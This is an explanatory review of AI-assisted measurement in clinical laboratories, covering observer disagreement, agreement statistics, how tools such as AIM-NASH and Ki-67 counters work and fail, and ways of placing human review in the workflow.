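# AI-assisted measurement in clinical laboratories: observer variation, operator time and human review

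## What clinical laboratories measure by eye, and how far readers disagree

In AI-assisted measurement, software proposes a count, percentage, grade or dimension from an image, and a person checks it. Clinical laboratories, in the broad sense used here, examine tissue (pathology), loose cells (cytology), blood (haematology), microbes and embryos, and include units that measure the heart by ultrasound. Many of their results come from analysers that need little human judgement, but others still depend on a person who looks at an image and assigns a number or category. Here, "reader" means any such person, whether a pathologist, technologist, sonographer or embryologist, and "measurement tool" means the software.

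Readers who look at the same sample often report different results. This disagreement and the time the work takes are the main reasons for using measurement tools, so we start with how much readers disagree without software.

### Five measurements and the decisions that hang on them

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist marks an area on the slide and estimates the percentage of cells in it that are cancerous, called the tumour cell percentage. The test uses genetic material from all the cells mixed together, so healthy cells dilute the signal from the tumour. Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, put the usual minimum tumour cell percentage at 20% to 30% for tests that look for several gene alterations at once. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may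 test a sample with too small a share of tumour cells and miss an alteration. In Japan, nine such alterations guide the choice of first treatment for this type of lung cancer.

The Ki-67 index measures how fast a tumour is growing. Ki-67 is a protein in the nuclei of dividing cells. Immunohistochemistry, which stains a chosen protein in tissue, turns those nuclei brown, and the index is the percentage of tumour nuclei that are stained. Oncologists use it mainly in breast cancers that respond to hormones, to help judge whether a patient should also have chemotherapy. The US licence for the drug abemaciclib in early breast cancer required an index of at least 20% until the regulator dropped that condition in March 2023, according to the European Society for Medical Oncology's notice *FDA expands early breast cancer indication for abemaciclib with endocrine therapy* (2023).

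Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the pattern in which its glands grow. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* explains that the system dates from 1966 and originally had five patterns, of which only 3, 4 and 5 remain in common use. The Gleason score adds two patterns, with the dominant one first, so 3+4 and 4+3 both make 7 but describe different tumours. The newer Grade Groups separate these two scores: 3+3 is Group 1, 3+4 is Group 2, 4+3 is Group 3, a score of 8 is Group 4, and 9 or 10 is Group 5. After a biopsy, a team of specialists uses the grade to decide whether to offer treatment or active surveillance, which *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes as monitoring that delays or avoids radical treatment.

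Pathologists also disagree when they stage liver fibrosis, or scarring. They examine a needle biopsy and score the amount and arrangement of scar tissue, commonly from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis). The stage affects who receives drug treatment, who can enter a trial, and who needs regular checks for liver cancer.

The fifth measurement comes from ultrasound. Left ventricular ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat:

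ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full

A sonographer or cardiologist traces the inner border of the chamber at both moments, and software converts the outlines into volumes. Most guidelines use the resulting ejection fraction to select patients for implanted defibrillators and to time heart valve replacement (Vancheri, Longo and Henein, 2024, *Left ventricular ejection fraction*). For resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment that coordinates the heart's contraction, *Echocardiography and cardiac resynchronisation therapy, friends or foes?* gives the international cut-off as 35% or below.

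### Why readers differ

Some of the difference between results arises before anyone reads a slide or recording. A biopsy needle removes a very small piece of a tumour; in the Japanese lung cancer samples that Hatanaka and colleagues collected, the median volume was 1.39 cubic millimetres. Laboratories also stain samples differently. *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?* (Varga, Diebold and colleagues, 2012) lists the Ki-67 protocols of twelve institutes, with antibody dilutions from ready-to-use to 1 in 600. In ultrasound, the image changes with the imaging plane and the patient's position and heart rate. An agreement study that gives every reader the same slide or recording excludes these sources of variation, so it probably understates how much a patient's results would differ at another hospital.

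Tumours are uneven, so the reader's choice of region can also greatly change the result. One tumour in *Global scoring method of Ki67 immunohistochemistry in breast cancer demonstrates improved concordance* (Boyaci, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had a Ki-67 index of 39% in its "hot spot", the area with the densest staining. Four fields chosen to represent the whole tumour gave 10%, 17%, 24% and 31%, and an overall score of 20%. When eight neuropathologists assessed 30 rare brain tumours for *Outcome-associated factors in a molecularly defined cohort of central neurocytoma*, their Ki-67 estimates often varied substantially even where they had picked the same hot spot.

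Estimating instead of counting adds further error. A sample can contain several thousand to several hundred thousand nucleated cells, too many to count, so pathologists estimate the tumour cell percentage at a glance. Hatanaka and colleagues suggest that many base this estimate on the area that tumour tissue covers. Tumour cells are usually larger than the lymphocytes and supporting cells around them, so judging by area gives too high a percentage. In one of their biopsy cases, the local estimate was 80% and the expert panel's was 20%.

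Pathologists can disagree about where one category ends and the next begins even when they view the same region with the same staining. Egevad, Delahunt and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Pathology Imagebase for standardisation of prostate cancer grading*, gave 24 international experts the same photographs of 90 prostate biopsies. Fewer than two thirds of the panel agreed on a grade for 40 of the biopsies, and in 32 of those 40 the disagreement was mainly between two neighbouring grades. Growth patterns form a continuum, and each expert divides it at a slightly different point. Measuring ejection fraction requires similar judgements. *Exploration of the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Heart Failure* lists the tracing of the chamber's border and the choice of video frame among the reasons why one physician gets different values on different occasions.

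Fatigue very likely contributes as well, since counting hundreds of nuclei is tedious and laboratories are busy. Its share is hard to quantify because fatigue can't be separated from the other causes in a study that records only the readers' numbers.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-observer variation is the difference between readers who measure the same sample. Intra-observer variation is the difference between one reader's measurements of the same sample on separate occasions. The simplest summary of either is the percentage of samples on which the two readings match, but two people who assigned categories at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

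κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion that chance would produce, given how often each reader uses each category. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate:

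| | Second reader: abnormal | Second reader: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First reader: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two readers agree on 17 of the 20, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. The first reader calls 30% abnormal and the second 45%, so chance alone would give an agreement of (0.30 × 0.45) + (0.70 × 0.55) = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

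The same raw agreement can also give a kappa near zero. Suppose that abnormal recordings are rare. The first reader calls two of the 20 abnormal, the second calls a different one abnormal, and they agree that the other 17 are normal. Raw agreement is again 0.85, but chance agreement is now (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.86, so kappa is −0.07. The low kappa makes some sense, because the readers did not agree on a single abnormal case. But kappa depends on the mix of samples as well as on the readers' skill, and it tends to be low when the samples are very similar. Real laboratory figures show a smaller gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Reproducibility of Immunohistochemical Testing of Estrogen Receptors, Progesterone Receptors*, ten Vietnamese laboratories tested 40 breast cancers and agreed in 84% of results on whether Ki-67 reached 30%, with a kappa of 0.647.

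Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. For ordered categories such as Grade Groups, researchers often prefer weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the proportion of samples that the first reader put in category i and the second in category j, eᵢⱼ is the proportion expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance between the categories, so the penalty is 1 for Group 1 against Group 2 and 4 for Group 1 against Group 5. Quadratic weights square the distance, so these penalties become 1 and 16. Because the penalties differ, linearly and quadratically weighted kappa give different values for the same readings, and neither is directly comparable with unweighted kappa.

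Percentages and volumes need other statistics. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = (SD / mean) × 100%

Laboratories routinely use the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, to describe analysers. *Performance Evaluation of the New High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I Immunoassay*, for example, uses it for a blood test for heart damage. The CV can also describe how far human readers disagree. In the Swiss Ki-67 study, 15 pathologists estimated one tumour by eye in areas they chose themselves, giving a mean of 13.9% and a standard deviation of 6.8, a CV of 49%. When they counted nuclei inside areas already marked for them, the mean was 14.6% and the standard deviation 3.6, a CV of 25%.

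Limits of agreement describe how far apart two measurements of the same thing are likely to be. The calculation, set out in *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, starts from the differences between paired measurements and takes their mean and standard deviation:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 2 × SD of the differences

About 95% of future differences should fall inside these limits. Researchers should ideally decide on clinical grounds how narrow the limits need to be before they see the data.

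The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of readings that comes from real differences between the samples, rather than from the readers or measurement error. Like kappa, it depends on the samples. Errors of ten percentage points lower the ICC only slightly when tumour cell percentages run from 5% to 95%, but greatly when every sample lies between 20% and 40%. Some versions of the ICC are unaffected by a reader who is always ten points too high. A laboratory with a fixed cut-off needs the "absolute agreement" version, which counts that consistent difference as error.

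### How large the disagreement is

ASTRAL, the study by Hatanaka and colleagues, is a recent and fairly realistic test of how well pathologists agree on tumour cell percentage. Eleven Japanese centres enrolled patients with advanced lung cancer between March 2022 and February 2023. Local pathologists assessed the glass slides as part of routine care. Three central pathologists with special expertise then assessed whole-slide images (high-resolution scans read on a screen) of the same slides, first independently and then in discussion until they reached a consensus. For 204 samples, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the local and central results was 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.483 to 0.674). The two results were within ten percentage points of each other in 125 samples and more than 20 points apart in 41, a fifth of the total. Local pathologists gave the higher figure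 in half of all samples and the lower one in about a third.

Nearly all the centres were specialist cancer hospitals, and the three central pathologists also disagreed with one another, so this was not simply a case of experts correcting amateurs. Before they conferred, the three gave the same figure for only 7 of the 204 samples, and in 107 samples all three differed. They reported in steps of five or ten points, so some of these differences were small, but they still had to negotiate the reference standard (the result treated as correct), and the true percentages are unknown.

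ASTRAL also tested a measurement tool from the Japanese company NEC, which detects individual nuclei and classifies each as tumour or not. Its ICC was 0.652 with the central panel and 0.465 with the local pathologists. The ICC with the panel was higher than the 0.588 between the two human groups, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. The local pathologists tended to estimate higher than the panel, whereas the tool tended to estimate lower, doing so in about half of the samples. Hatanaka and colleagues speculate that low estimates are less likely to lead to missed mutations, but they could also lead a laboratory to reject a usable sample. The pathologists worked without the tool's results, so the study doesn't show how seeing those results would affect their estimates.

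Five of the genetic tests in ASTRAL failed. The central panel and the tool had both put all five samples below 30% tumour cells, while the local pathologists had put four of them at 30% or more. That fits the worry about overestimates, though there were only five failures and these samples also tended to be small.

In a 2012 Swiss study of Ki-67, Varga and colleagues examined the causes of disagreement unusually thoroughly. They first had five pathologists assess ten breast cancers of all grades. Agreement looked good, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.72 across three bands (divided at 8% and 15%). For the five tumours of intermediate grade, where oncologists most want guidance, kappas fell to between 0.17 and 0.49. The researchers then sent three intermediate-grade tumours to 15 pathologists, whose kappas on centrally stained slides were 0.04 to 0.14.

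Varga and colleagues tested the obvious explanations for the disagreement. Central staining improved agreement slightly, and marking the region in advance made no difference. Some pathologists counted only dark nuclei and others included faint ones, but those who counted more nuclei on a set of test photographs did not report higher indices on the slides. Four months later the same pathologists repeated the task with written guidance and a reference plate of agreed positive nuclei, and the kappas between readers were 0.01 to 0.04. Individual pathologists also agreed poorly with themselves, with intra-observer kappas of 0.00 to 0.35. Varga and colleagues concluded that estimating by eye gave more consistent results than counting, but in their second round the spread of values was smaller for counting.

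Kappas this close to zero need careful interpretation. The average readings for the three tumours lay between roughly 11% and 16%, close together and close to the 15% boundary, and kappa falls sharply under those conditions. But the scatter was real, since some pathologists scored the same tumour between 5% and 10% on one occasion and above 25% on the other.

Boyaci and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from the routine records of more than 4,300 patients at two Stockholm clinics. Pathologists within a clinic hardly differed from one another, but the clinics did. With hot-spot scoring, 52.4% of cases at one clinic and 41.9% at the other counted as high. The clinics' distributions became more alike after both switched to scoring the whole tumour. But each pathologist had scored different patients, so the comparison can reveal whether someone habitually scores high, but not whether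 two colleagues would give the same tumour the same score. The switch also introduced a counting tool that the pathologist could correct, so software may explain some of the improvement. The Swiss and Swedish results are compatible, but only the Swiss design measures agreement on an individual patient. *Biomarkers in breast cancer 2024*, a Spanish consensus statement, accepts visual scoring as reliable only below 5% and above 30%.

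Gleason grading has the longest record. Browning and colleagues summarise the published kappas as 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists in urological pathology; the pathologists in their own study reached 0.63. In *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001), ten urological pathologists graded 46 biopsies, and each one's weighted kappa against the others was between 0.56 and 0.70. For the companion paper of the same name, Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001) sent 38 biopsies to 41 general pathologists in the US state of Georgia and obtained an unweighted kappa of 0.435. At least seven of ten specialists had already agreed on each of those 38 cases, so the general pathologists had the easier set. However, the specialists' own unweighted kappas, with scores sorted into four groups, were only 0.47 to 0.64. Specialists probably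 do agree more than general pathologists, but comparing weighted kappas with an unweighted one exaggerates the difference.

Experts also disagree. The 24 experts in the study by Egevad and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.67, and the values for pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.89. They agreed most on Group 1 and least on Group 3, where they reached consensus on 3 of 14 cases. The researchers had chosen cases with a wide spread of appearances, and ordinary biopsies, many of them Group 1, would produce better agreement. Agreement also depends on what readers are asked to judge. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six pathologists reviewed biopsies from a group of 100 men. Their kappa was 0.90 on whether cancer was present and 0.67 on whether it was serious enough to count as clinically significant.

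Two readers of heart ultrasound can agree closely on average and still differ widely on individual patients. In *Assessment of left ventricular ejection fraction in patients eligible for ICD therapy*, a study of candidates for implanted defibrillators, two readers' measurements of ejection fraction differed by a mean of only 1.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 6.7, which gives limits of agreement of about −12 to +15 points. When one reader measured twice, the standard deviation was no better, at 7.6. On magnetic resonance images, which show the chamber more clearly, the standard deviation was 3.5 between readers and 2.7 for one reader measuring twice, so much of the scatter seems to come from the ultrasound image and not from carelessness.

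### A few nuclei either side of a line

Disagreement between readers does little harm if both readings lead to the same treatment, but near a cut-off a very small difference can change it. The Stockholm guidelines that Boyaci and colleagues describe class a Ki-67 index of 6% to 29% as intermediate and anything higher as high. The pathologist counts 400 tumour cells, 100 in each of four fields. A patient might have a grade 2 tumour of moderate size that responds to hormones and lacks the growth-factor receptor HER2. If the four fields carry equal weight and one reader marks 116 nuclei as stained, the patient's index is 29%, and the guidelines recommend testing the tumour's gene activity to help decide about chemotherapy. If a second reader also counts four faint nuclei as stained, the index is 30%. The recommendation then no longer applies, and her doctors decide about chemotherapy from Ki-67,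 tumour size, grade and receptor status.

A measurement tool applies the same rule to all 400 nuclei, but someone must still decide whether its result goes into the report without review. In human-in-the-loop use, a reader reviews the tool's measurement for each patient before the laboratory reports it and has the authority to change it, whether the sample goes first to the reader or to the tool. In full automation, the measurement enters the report or triggers the next step without a reader reviewing that case, even if staff later audit the tool's performance.

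## How the software turns an image into a measurement

A measurement tool's rule comes partly from its programmers and partly from thousands of examples that pathologists have labelled by hand. Tools that report a percentage generally detect and count individual cells, while those that report a grade often map the tissue first and then derive a score from the map. The two designs produce different kinds of errors, and a reader can check a count more fully than a grade.

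### Detecting and counting cells

The Ki-67 index is one count divided by another, so software can calculate it much as a pathologist would, by counting nuclei. Tsuneki, Li and Kanavati (2026), in *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification*, tested such a tool at the Japanese company Medmain. They used 320 tumour specimens from one Tokyo hospital, about half of them breast cancers and the rest from the lung, stomach, colon and uterus. Experts labelled about 142,000 nuclei in selected regions as stained and 340,000 as unstained.

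The tool first finds the nuclei with StarDist, a publicly available program. For each nucleus, StarDist estimates the distance from a central point to the edge in many directions, then joins the resulting edge points to form an outline. Because every outline has its own centre, the program can separate nuclei that touch or partly overlap.

The tool then cuts out a square of 32 by 32 pixels around each nucleus and passes it to a small convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine the responses. The output is the probability that the nucleus is stained, and training adjusts the filters until this output matches the human labels as closely as possible. Staining is easy to judge because it depends mostly on colour. Given one stained and one unstained nucleus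 chosen at random, the network gives the stained one the higher probability 98% of the time, compared with 91% for a simple colour threshold.

Finally, the tool divides the number of stained nuclei by the total number of nuclei it detected. The network classifies nuclei only as stained or unstained and has no category for non-tumour cells. If 100 unstained lymphocytes lie among 1,000 tumour cells, 180 of them stained, the tool divides 180 by 1,100 and reports 16.4% instead of 18%. Tsuneki and colleagues kept only nuclei from tumour regions, but in daily use a person or another program has to draw those regions accurately.

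To test the tool, three pathologists with more than ten years' experience each assessed 20 regions, each from a different slide, using their usual methods. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97). With the tool added as a fourth reader it was 0.95 (0.89 to 0.98), so the tool differed from the pathologists no more than they differed from one another. The tool's estimates differed from the reference standard, the median of the three pathologists' estimates, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It put 19 of the 20 regions in the same band (below 10%, 10% to 20%, or above 20%) as the median, for a kappa of 0.87.

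This was a fairly easy test. The pathologists' median was above 20% in 16 of the 20 regions, and only two regions fell in the middle band, where the Swiss pathologists had agreed so poorly. Everyone also looked at the same small regions, which removed disagreement about where to count, and all the slides came from one hospital and one scanner. The result shows that the tool can count stained nuclei about as well as experienced people when the region is already chosen and the stain is familiar.

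The tool's errors were mostly in one direction, which is more interesting than their size. Its average difference from the median was 3.3 points ignoring the sign and 2.5 points keeping it. The second figure would have been close to zero if overestimates and underestimates had balanced. Together, the two figures imply that nearly 90% of the total error lay on one side. Tsuneki and colleagues describe the bias as minimal, and with 20 regions some of it may be chance, but an error with a constant direction behaves quite differently from random scatter.

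### Errors that more counting does not remove

Suppose a region contains 1,000 tumour cells and 180 of them are stained, so the true index is 18%. A tool detects 95% of stained nuclei but only 80% of unstained ones, perhaps because dark brown nuclei stand out better than pale blue ones.

| | Truly present | Detected by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stained nuclei | 180 | 171 |
| Unstained nuclei | 820 | 656 |
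| Total | 1,000 | 827 |
| Index | 18.0% | 20.7% |

The tool has made no mistake about the colour of any nucleus it found, yet the result has crossed a 20% cut-off. In general, if p is the true index, a the share of stained nuclei that the tool detects and b the share of unstained ones:

reported index = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

If a tool detects stained and unstained nuclei at the same rate, the nuclei it misses don't change the percentage it reports. For a tumour in which 18% of nuclei are stained, a tool that misses a fifth of each kind still reports 18%. The percentage is wrong when the two detection rates differ. A tool that detects 80% of stained nuclei and 95% of unstained nuclei reports 15.6% for the same tumour.

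Counting more cells reduces chance error but doesn't remove the excess of 2.7 points. A pathologist who counts 400 cells in a tumour with a true index of 18% will be off by about two percentage points by chance, because a different 400 cells would have given a slightly different answer. Software that counts 10,000 cells reduces this error to about 0.4 points, so its result looks very precise but is still wrong. With these detection rates, the software puts every patient whose true index lies between 17.4% and 20% on the wrong side of the 20% cutoff, and running it again gives the same answer. Two pathologists who err in different directions would disagree, which might prompt someone to look again.

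A laboratory can correct for a constant error, unlike scatter. If careful hand counts on the laboratory's own slides show that the tool reads high by a known amount, staff can adjust the tool or the cut-off. The correction holds only while the detection rates stay the same, and they may change with the stain.

Similar software measures the HER2 gene in breast cancer. *Computational methods, clinical evidence, and translational readiness for artificial intelligence* (Badawy, 2026) reviews tools for a test that shows each copy of the gene as a silver dot. The software outlines the nuclei, counts the HER2 dots and the dots that mark chromosome 17, which carries the gene, and divides the first total by the second. An error in the outlines leads to an error in the ratio. The software will also count too few copies if it merges clustered dots into one.

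### From a tissue map to a liver score

Some measurements are scores that can't be reduced to a count of cells, such as those for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), until recently called non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH). In this disease, fat builds up in the liver and the tissue becomes inflamed and scarred. Drug trials use biopsy scores to decide which patients can enter and whether they have improved. The pathologist scores steatosis, or fat (0 to 3); lobular inflammation (0 to 3); ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells (0 to 2); and fibrosis, or scarring (0 to 4). The pathologist scores the first three on a slide with the routine haematoxylin and eosin stain, and fibrosis on a second slide with a trichrome stain, which colours scar tissue.

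AIM-NASH, a tool from the Boston company PathAI that is now called AIM-MASH, proposes all four scores. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) and a paper by PathAI and its partners, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024), document its construction unusually well.

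The first network looks for artefacts. It marks folded tissue, blurred areas and empty background, and the later steps leave these out.

Other convolutional networks then assign each remaining pixel to a type of tissue. On the routine slide, they mark fat, inflammation and ballooned cells, as well as features that look similar, such as inflammation around the portal tracts. On the trichrome slide, they separate scarring caused by disease from the fibrous tissue also found in a healthy liver, for example just under its outer capsule. For training, 76 pathologists drew 116,346 annotations on the slides. PathAI's own pathologists inspected the resulting maps and asked for extra annotations where the maps were wrong, and the developers then retrained the networks.

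The fibrosis stage depends on both the area of scar on the map and how the scar is arranged. Thin strands scattered through the tissue may cover the same area as a few bands that bridge it. AIM-NASH therefore turns the map into a graph, a set of points joined by links. The software groups neighbouring pixels into a few thousand clusters, records the position, shape and probable tissue type of each, and links each cluster to its five nearest neighbours. A graph neural network, which is designed for linked data, converts the graph into a number on a continuous scale, and the software divides that scale into grades. For steatosis, a value from 0 to 1 is grade 0, 1 to 2 is grade 1, and so on.

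To train the graph network, PathAI needed slides that already had scores, and pathologists disagree about scores. The European Medicines Agency's document says that ten pathologists supplied them; Iyer and colleagues mention eight in one passage and five in another. Instead of averaging their scores, the developers gave each pathologist a personal correction:

pathologist's score = estimate for the tissue + that pathologist's usual deviation

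If one pathologist tends to score half a grade above the others, training attributes the half grade to that pathologist's deviation and not to the tissue. When the tool scores a new biopsy, it uses only the estimate for the tissue, which keeps one person's severity out of the result. But this method can only remove differences among the pathologists who took part. If all of them overcall mild inflammation, the error can't be detected from the data and remains in the estimate.

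The reader can also switch on coloured overlays that show where the networks found each feature. PathAI had three liver pathologists judge these overlays on 160 small square frames per feature. To pass, an overlay had to capture the feature adequately in more than 85% of the frames that contained it, and the lower end of the confidence interval also had to be above 85%. Fat, inflammation, fibrosis and artefacts passed, with success rates of 94% to 99%. Ballooning reached 87%, but its confidence interval began at 83%, so the study formally failed.

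The failure was partly due to the three pathologists judging the ballooning overlay, who disagreed about what it should cover, making its accuracy hard to assess. Two of them gave it success rates of 96% and 94%, and the third gave it 72%. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third pathologist saw ballooned cells in 111 frames, while the others saw them in 92 and 71. Of the 118 frames in which at least one pathologist saw ballooning, all three saw it in only 65. For fat, all three saw it in 158 of 159.

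The overlays also show only part of how the software reaches its result. When a Ki-67 tool marks each nucleus, a pathologist can look for missed cells and recalculate the percentage of positive nuclei. A pathologist using AIM-NASH can check whether the map of scar tissue looks right, but cannot see how the graph network used that map to assign stage 2 rather than stage 3.

### The same file and the same slide

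Unlike a pathologist, one version of the software always gives the same score for the same image file. When PathAI ran AIM-NASH five times on the same files, the scores agreed perfectly, and Iyer and colleagues also found perfect agreement over ten runs. But a laboratory measures a patient's tissue, and these results don't show that the software would give the same score for another image of that tissue.

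PathAI therefore rescanned the same glass slides, using roughly 140 biopsies. To test repeatability (agreement under the same conditions), one operator scanned the slides on one scanner on three separate days. To test reproducibility (agreement under changed conditions), three sites scanned them with different operators and different scanners of the same model. The figures below, from the European Medicines Agency, are the percentages of scores that matched exactly. The last column shows how often two pathologists agreed when they scored the same biopsies without the tool.

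| Feature | AIM-NASH, rescanned on three days | AIM-NASH, scanned at three sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Lobular inflammation | 96.3% | 84.7% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 95.8% | 91.2% | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 92.6% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

(A summary table in the agency's document swaps the rescanning figures for inflammation and ballooning. The values here are those that match the confidence intervals in Pulaski and colleagues.)

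A new scan on the same machine changed about one score in 14 for steatosis and fibrosis, and scanning at another site changed about one in seven. PathAI aimed to show agreement above 85%. It succeeded for all four features on rescanning, but only for ballooning across sites. Many of the changes probably occurred because grades divide a continuous scale. Two scans of a slide differ slightly in focus and brightness, which can move a biopsy's value from 1.98 to just over 2 and change its grade.

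Most of these changes did not affect the distinctions that matter most in a trial. The tool's results across the three sites matched 98.6% of the time on whether a biopsy showed cirrhosis, and 93.5% of the time on whether the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning reached the usual threshold for trial entry.

The comparison with pathologists slightly favors the software, because the last column compares different people while the others compare one tool with itself. A fairer comparison is with one pathologist who reads the same biopsy twice. For this, PathAI used published figures of 72% for steatosis, 55% for inflammation, 70% for ballooning and 72% for fibrosis. The European Medicines Agency regards the study behind these figures as something of a worst case for human readers. Even so, the gap is large, and AIM-NASH is very probably more consistent than a person working alone.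 But it is not necessarily more accurate. For inflammation, the most repeatable of the four scores, the tool's weighted kappa against an expert panel was only 0.41, about the same as individual pathologists achieved.

Two software tools can measure the same tumour differently, just as two pathologists can. *Ki-67 Proliferation Index in Pulmonary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* (Teoman, Turkmen Usta and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial Ki-67 tools from Roche and Virasoft on the same marked regions of 63 lung tumours. The paper gives both results for only one region, where Roche's tool gave 45.7% and Virasoft's 48.2%. Each tool used its own scanner, so either the software or the scan could explain the gap. The two tools ranked the tumours in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). A difference of 2.5 points hardly matters at 46%, but at 19% it could change a patient's category. A hospital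 that changes supplier might therefore see some patients reclassified without any change in their tumours.

### What breaks a tool

The AIM-NASH rescanning tests used no new sections or staining, so they leave out much of the variation between hospitals. Badawy lists tissue fixation, section thickness and stain strength among the causes of error in HER2 counting, and cites work in which accuracy fell sharply once image quality dropped below a threshold.

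AIM-NASH's agreement across sites on fibrosis was weaker for biopsies from one drug trial, REGENERATE. The European Medicines Agency's document attributes this to the trial's trichrome slides, many of which were several years old and had faded. Fading weakens the colour contrast between scar and normal tissue. Developers try to prepare for such variation by randomly changing the colours and brightness of the training images, as both PathAI and Medmain did, which helps with the changes they thought to simulate.

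A different scanner can also shift the result, since each model has its own optics and colour processing. PathAI validated AIM-NASH only on the Aperio AT2, and the agency's approval covers only that model. In 2022, *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1)* reported no significant difference between two scanners for a tool that measures PD-L1, a protein used to select patients for immunotherapy. But the test used six slides, too few to rule out a shift that would matter near a cut-off. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for a prostate biopsy tool, describes a more thorough test. It compares the tool's grades for 287 slides that the researchers scanned on five different scanners, and reports how many slides change grade between each pair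 of scanners.

Tools also do worse on tissue that was rare in their training. Liver trials mostly recruit patients with advanced scarring, so two thirds of the slides used to train AIM-NASH to stage fibrosis were stage 3 or 4, and only 59 of 1,292 were stage 0. Agreement across sites was about 70% for stages 0 and 1, compared with 87% overall, although the test included only 9 stage 0 and 12 stage 1 biopsies. PathAI had tried to compensate by using slides of the rare stages more often during training, but repeating the same 59 slides doesn't add new examples of how stage 0 tissue can look.

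According to PathAI, the training slides did not include coloured marker ink, tissue from other organs, biopsies broken into many fragments or slides with very little usable tissue. The agency thought these gaps fairly unimportant because a pathologist examines every case, so the tool's safety on unusual slides depends on the pathologist noticing them. Blurred images are less of a worry because, in a later study of about 1,500 biopsies, the tool gave no score for seven blurred slides, which is much better than giving a plausible but wrong score.

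The weakness that is hardest to see is in the training labels. Tsuneki and colleagues counted a nucleus as positive if it had any trace of brown. Some of the pathologists in the Swiss study counted only dark nuclei, and a tool trained on their labels would be just as consistent but would report a lower index for the same slide. The choice of training regions also matters. Badawy points out that experts tend to pick clear examples, and a tool trained on few borderline cells may do well in tests on similar clear examples but badly in routine work.

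The reference standard can also reflect one person's habits. *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*, a 2024 study, took its "true" Ki-67 values from the hand counts of one trainee pathologist, checked by one breast specialist. Both followed current guidelines, but another pair might have distinguished faint brown staining from background differently, which would have changed every error rate in the study.

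Poor labels can make a tool look worse than it is. *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* describes software that finds dividing cells. The software missed some cells that pathologists had marked, and many of the cells it picked out were unmarked. The study suggests inconsistent training labels were a likely cause. Yet the software agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been cells a different pathologist would have marked.

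## Where the person's judgement enters the workflow

A reader may not notice that a tool has missed pale nuclei or misread a faded slide. Much depends on whether the reader formed an opinion before seeing the tool's result and how much of the sample they examined. Most assisted workflows follow one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Order of steps | What the reader has seen before committing | Errors that someone can still catch | Cost in the reader's time |
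|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second read | The reader examines the sample and records a result. The tool's result then appears, and the reader keeps or revises the first one. | The sample only | Any error on which reader and tool disagree | A full reading, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Concurrent read | The tool runs first. The reader examines the sample with the tool's result on view and records a single result. | The sample and the tool's result | The tool's misses, if the reader still searches the whole sample | Up to a full reading, often less |
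| Review and accept | The tool produces the measurement. The reader compares it with the image, then accepts, corrects or rejects it. | The tool's result, and as much of the sample as the reader chooses to check | Errors that show up on the marked image | A check in place of a measurement |
| Selective review | The tool screens everything. The reader examines what it selects and records a result. | The selected fields, cells or cases | False alarms, but not misses | Depends on how much the tool selects |

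### What the order changes

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US Food and Drug Administration guidance for makers of radiology software, distinguishes second reading from concurrent reading. In a second read, the reader sees the software's output after completing a conventional interpretation. In a concurrent read, the output is available throughout. The guidance lists this timing among the factors that can affect performance, so a tool that performs well when used one way may not do so when used the other way.

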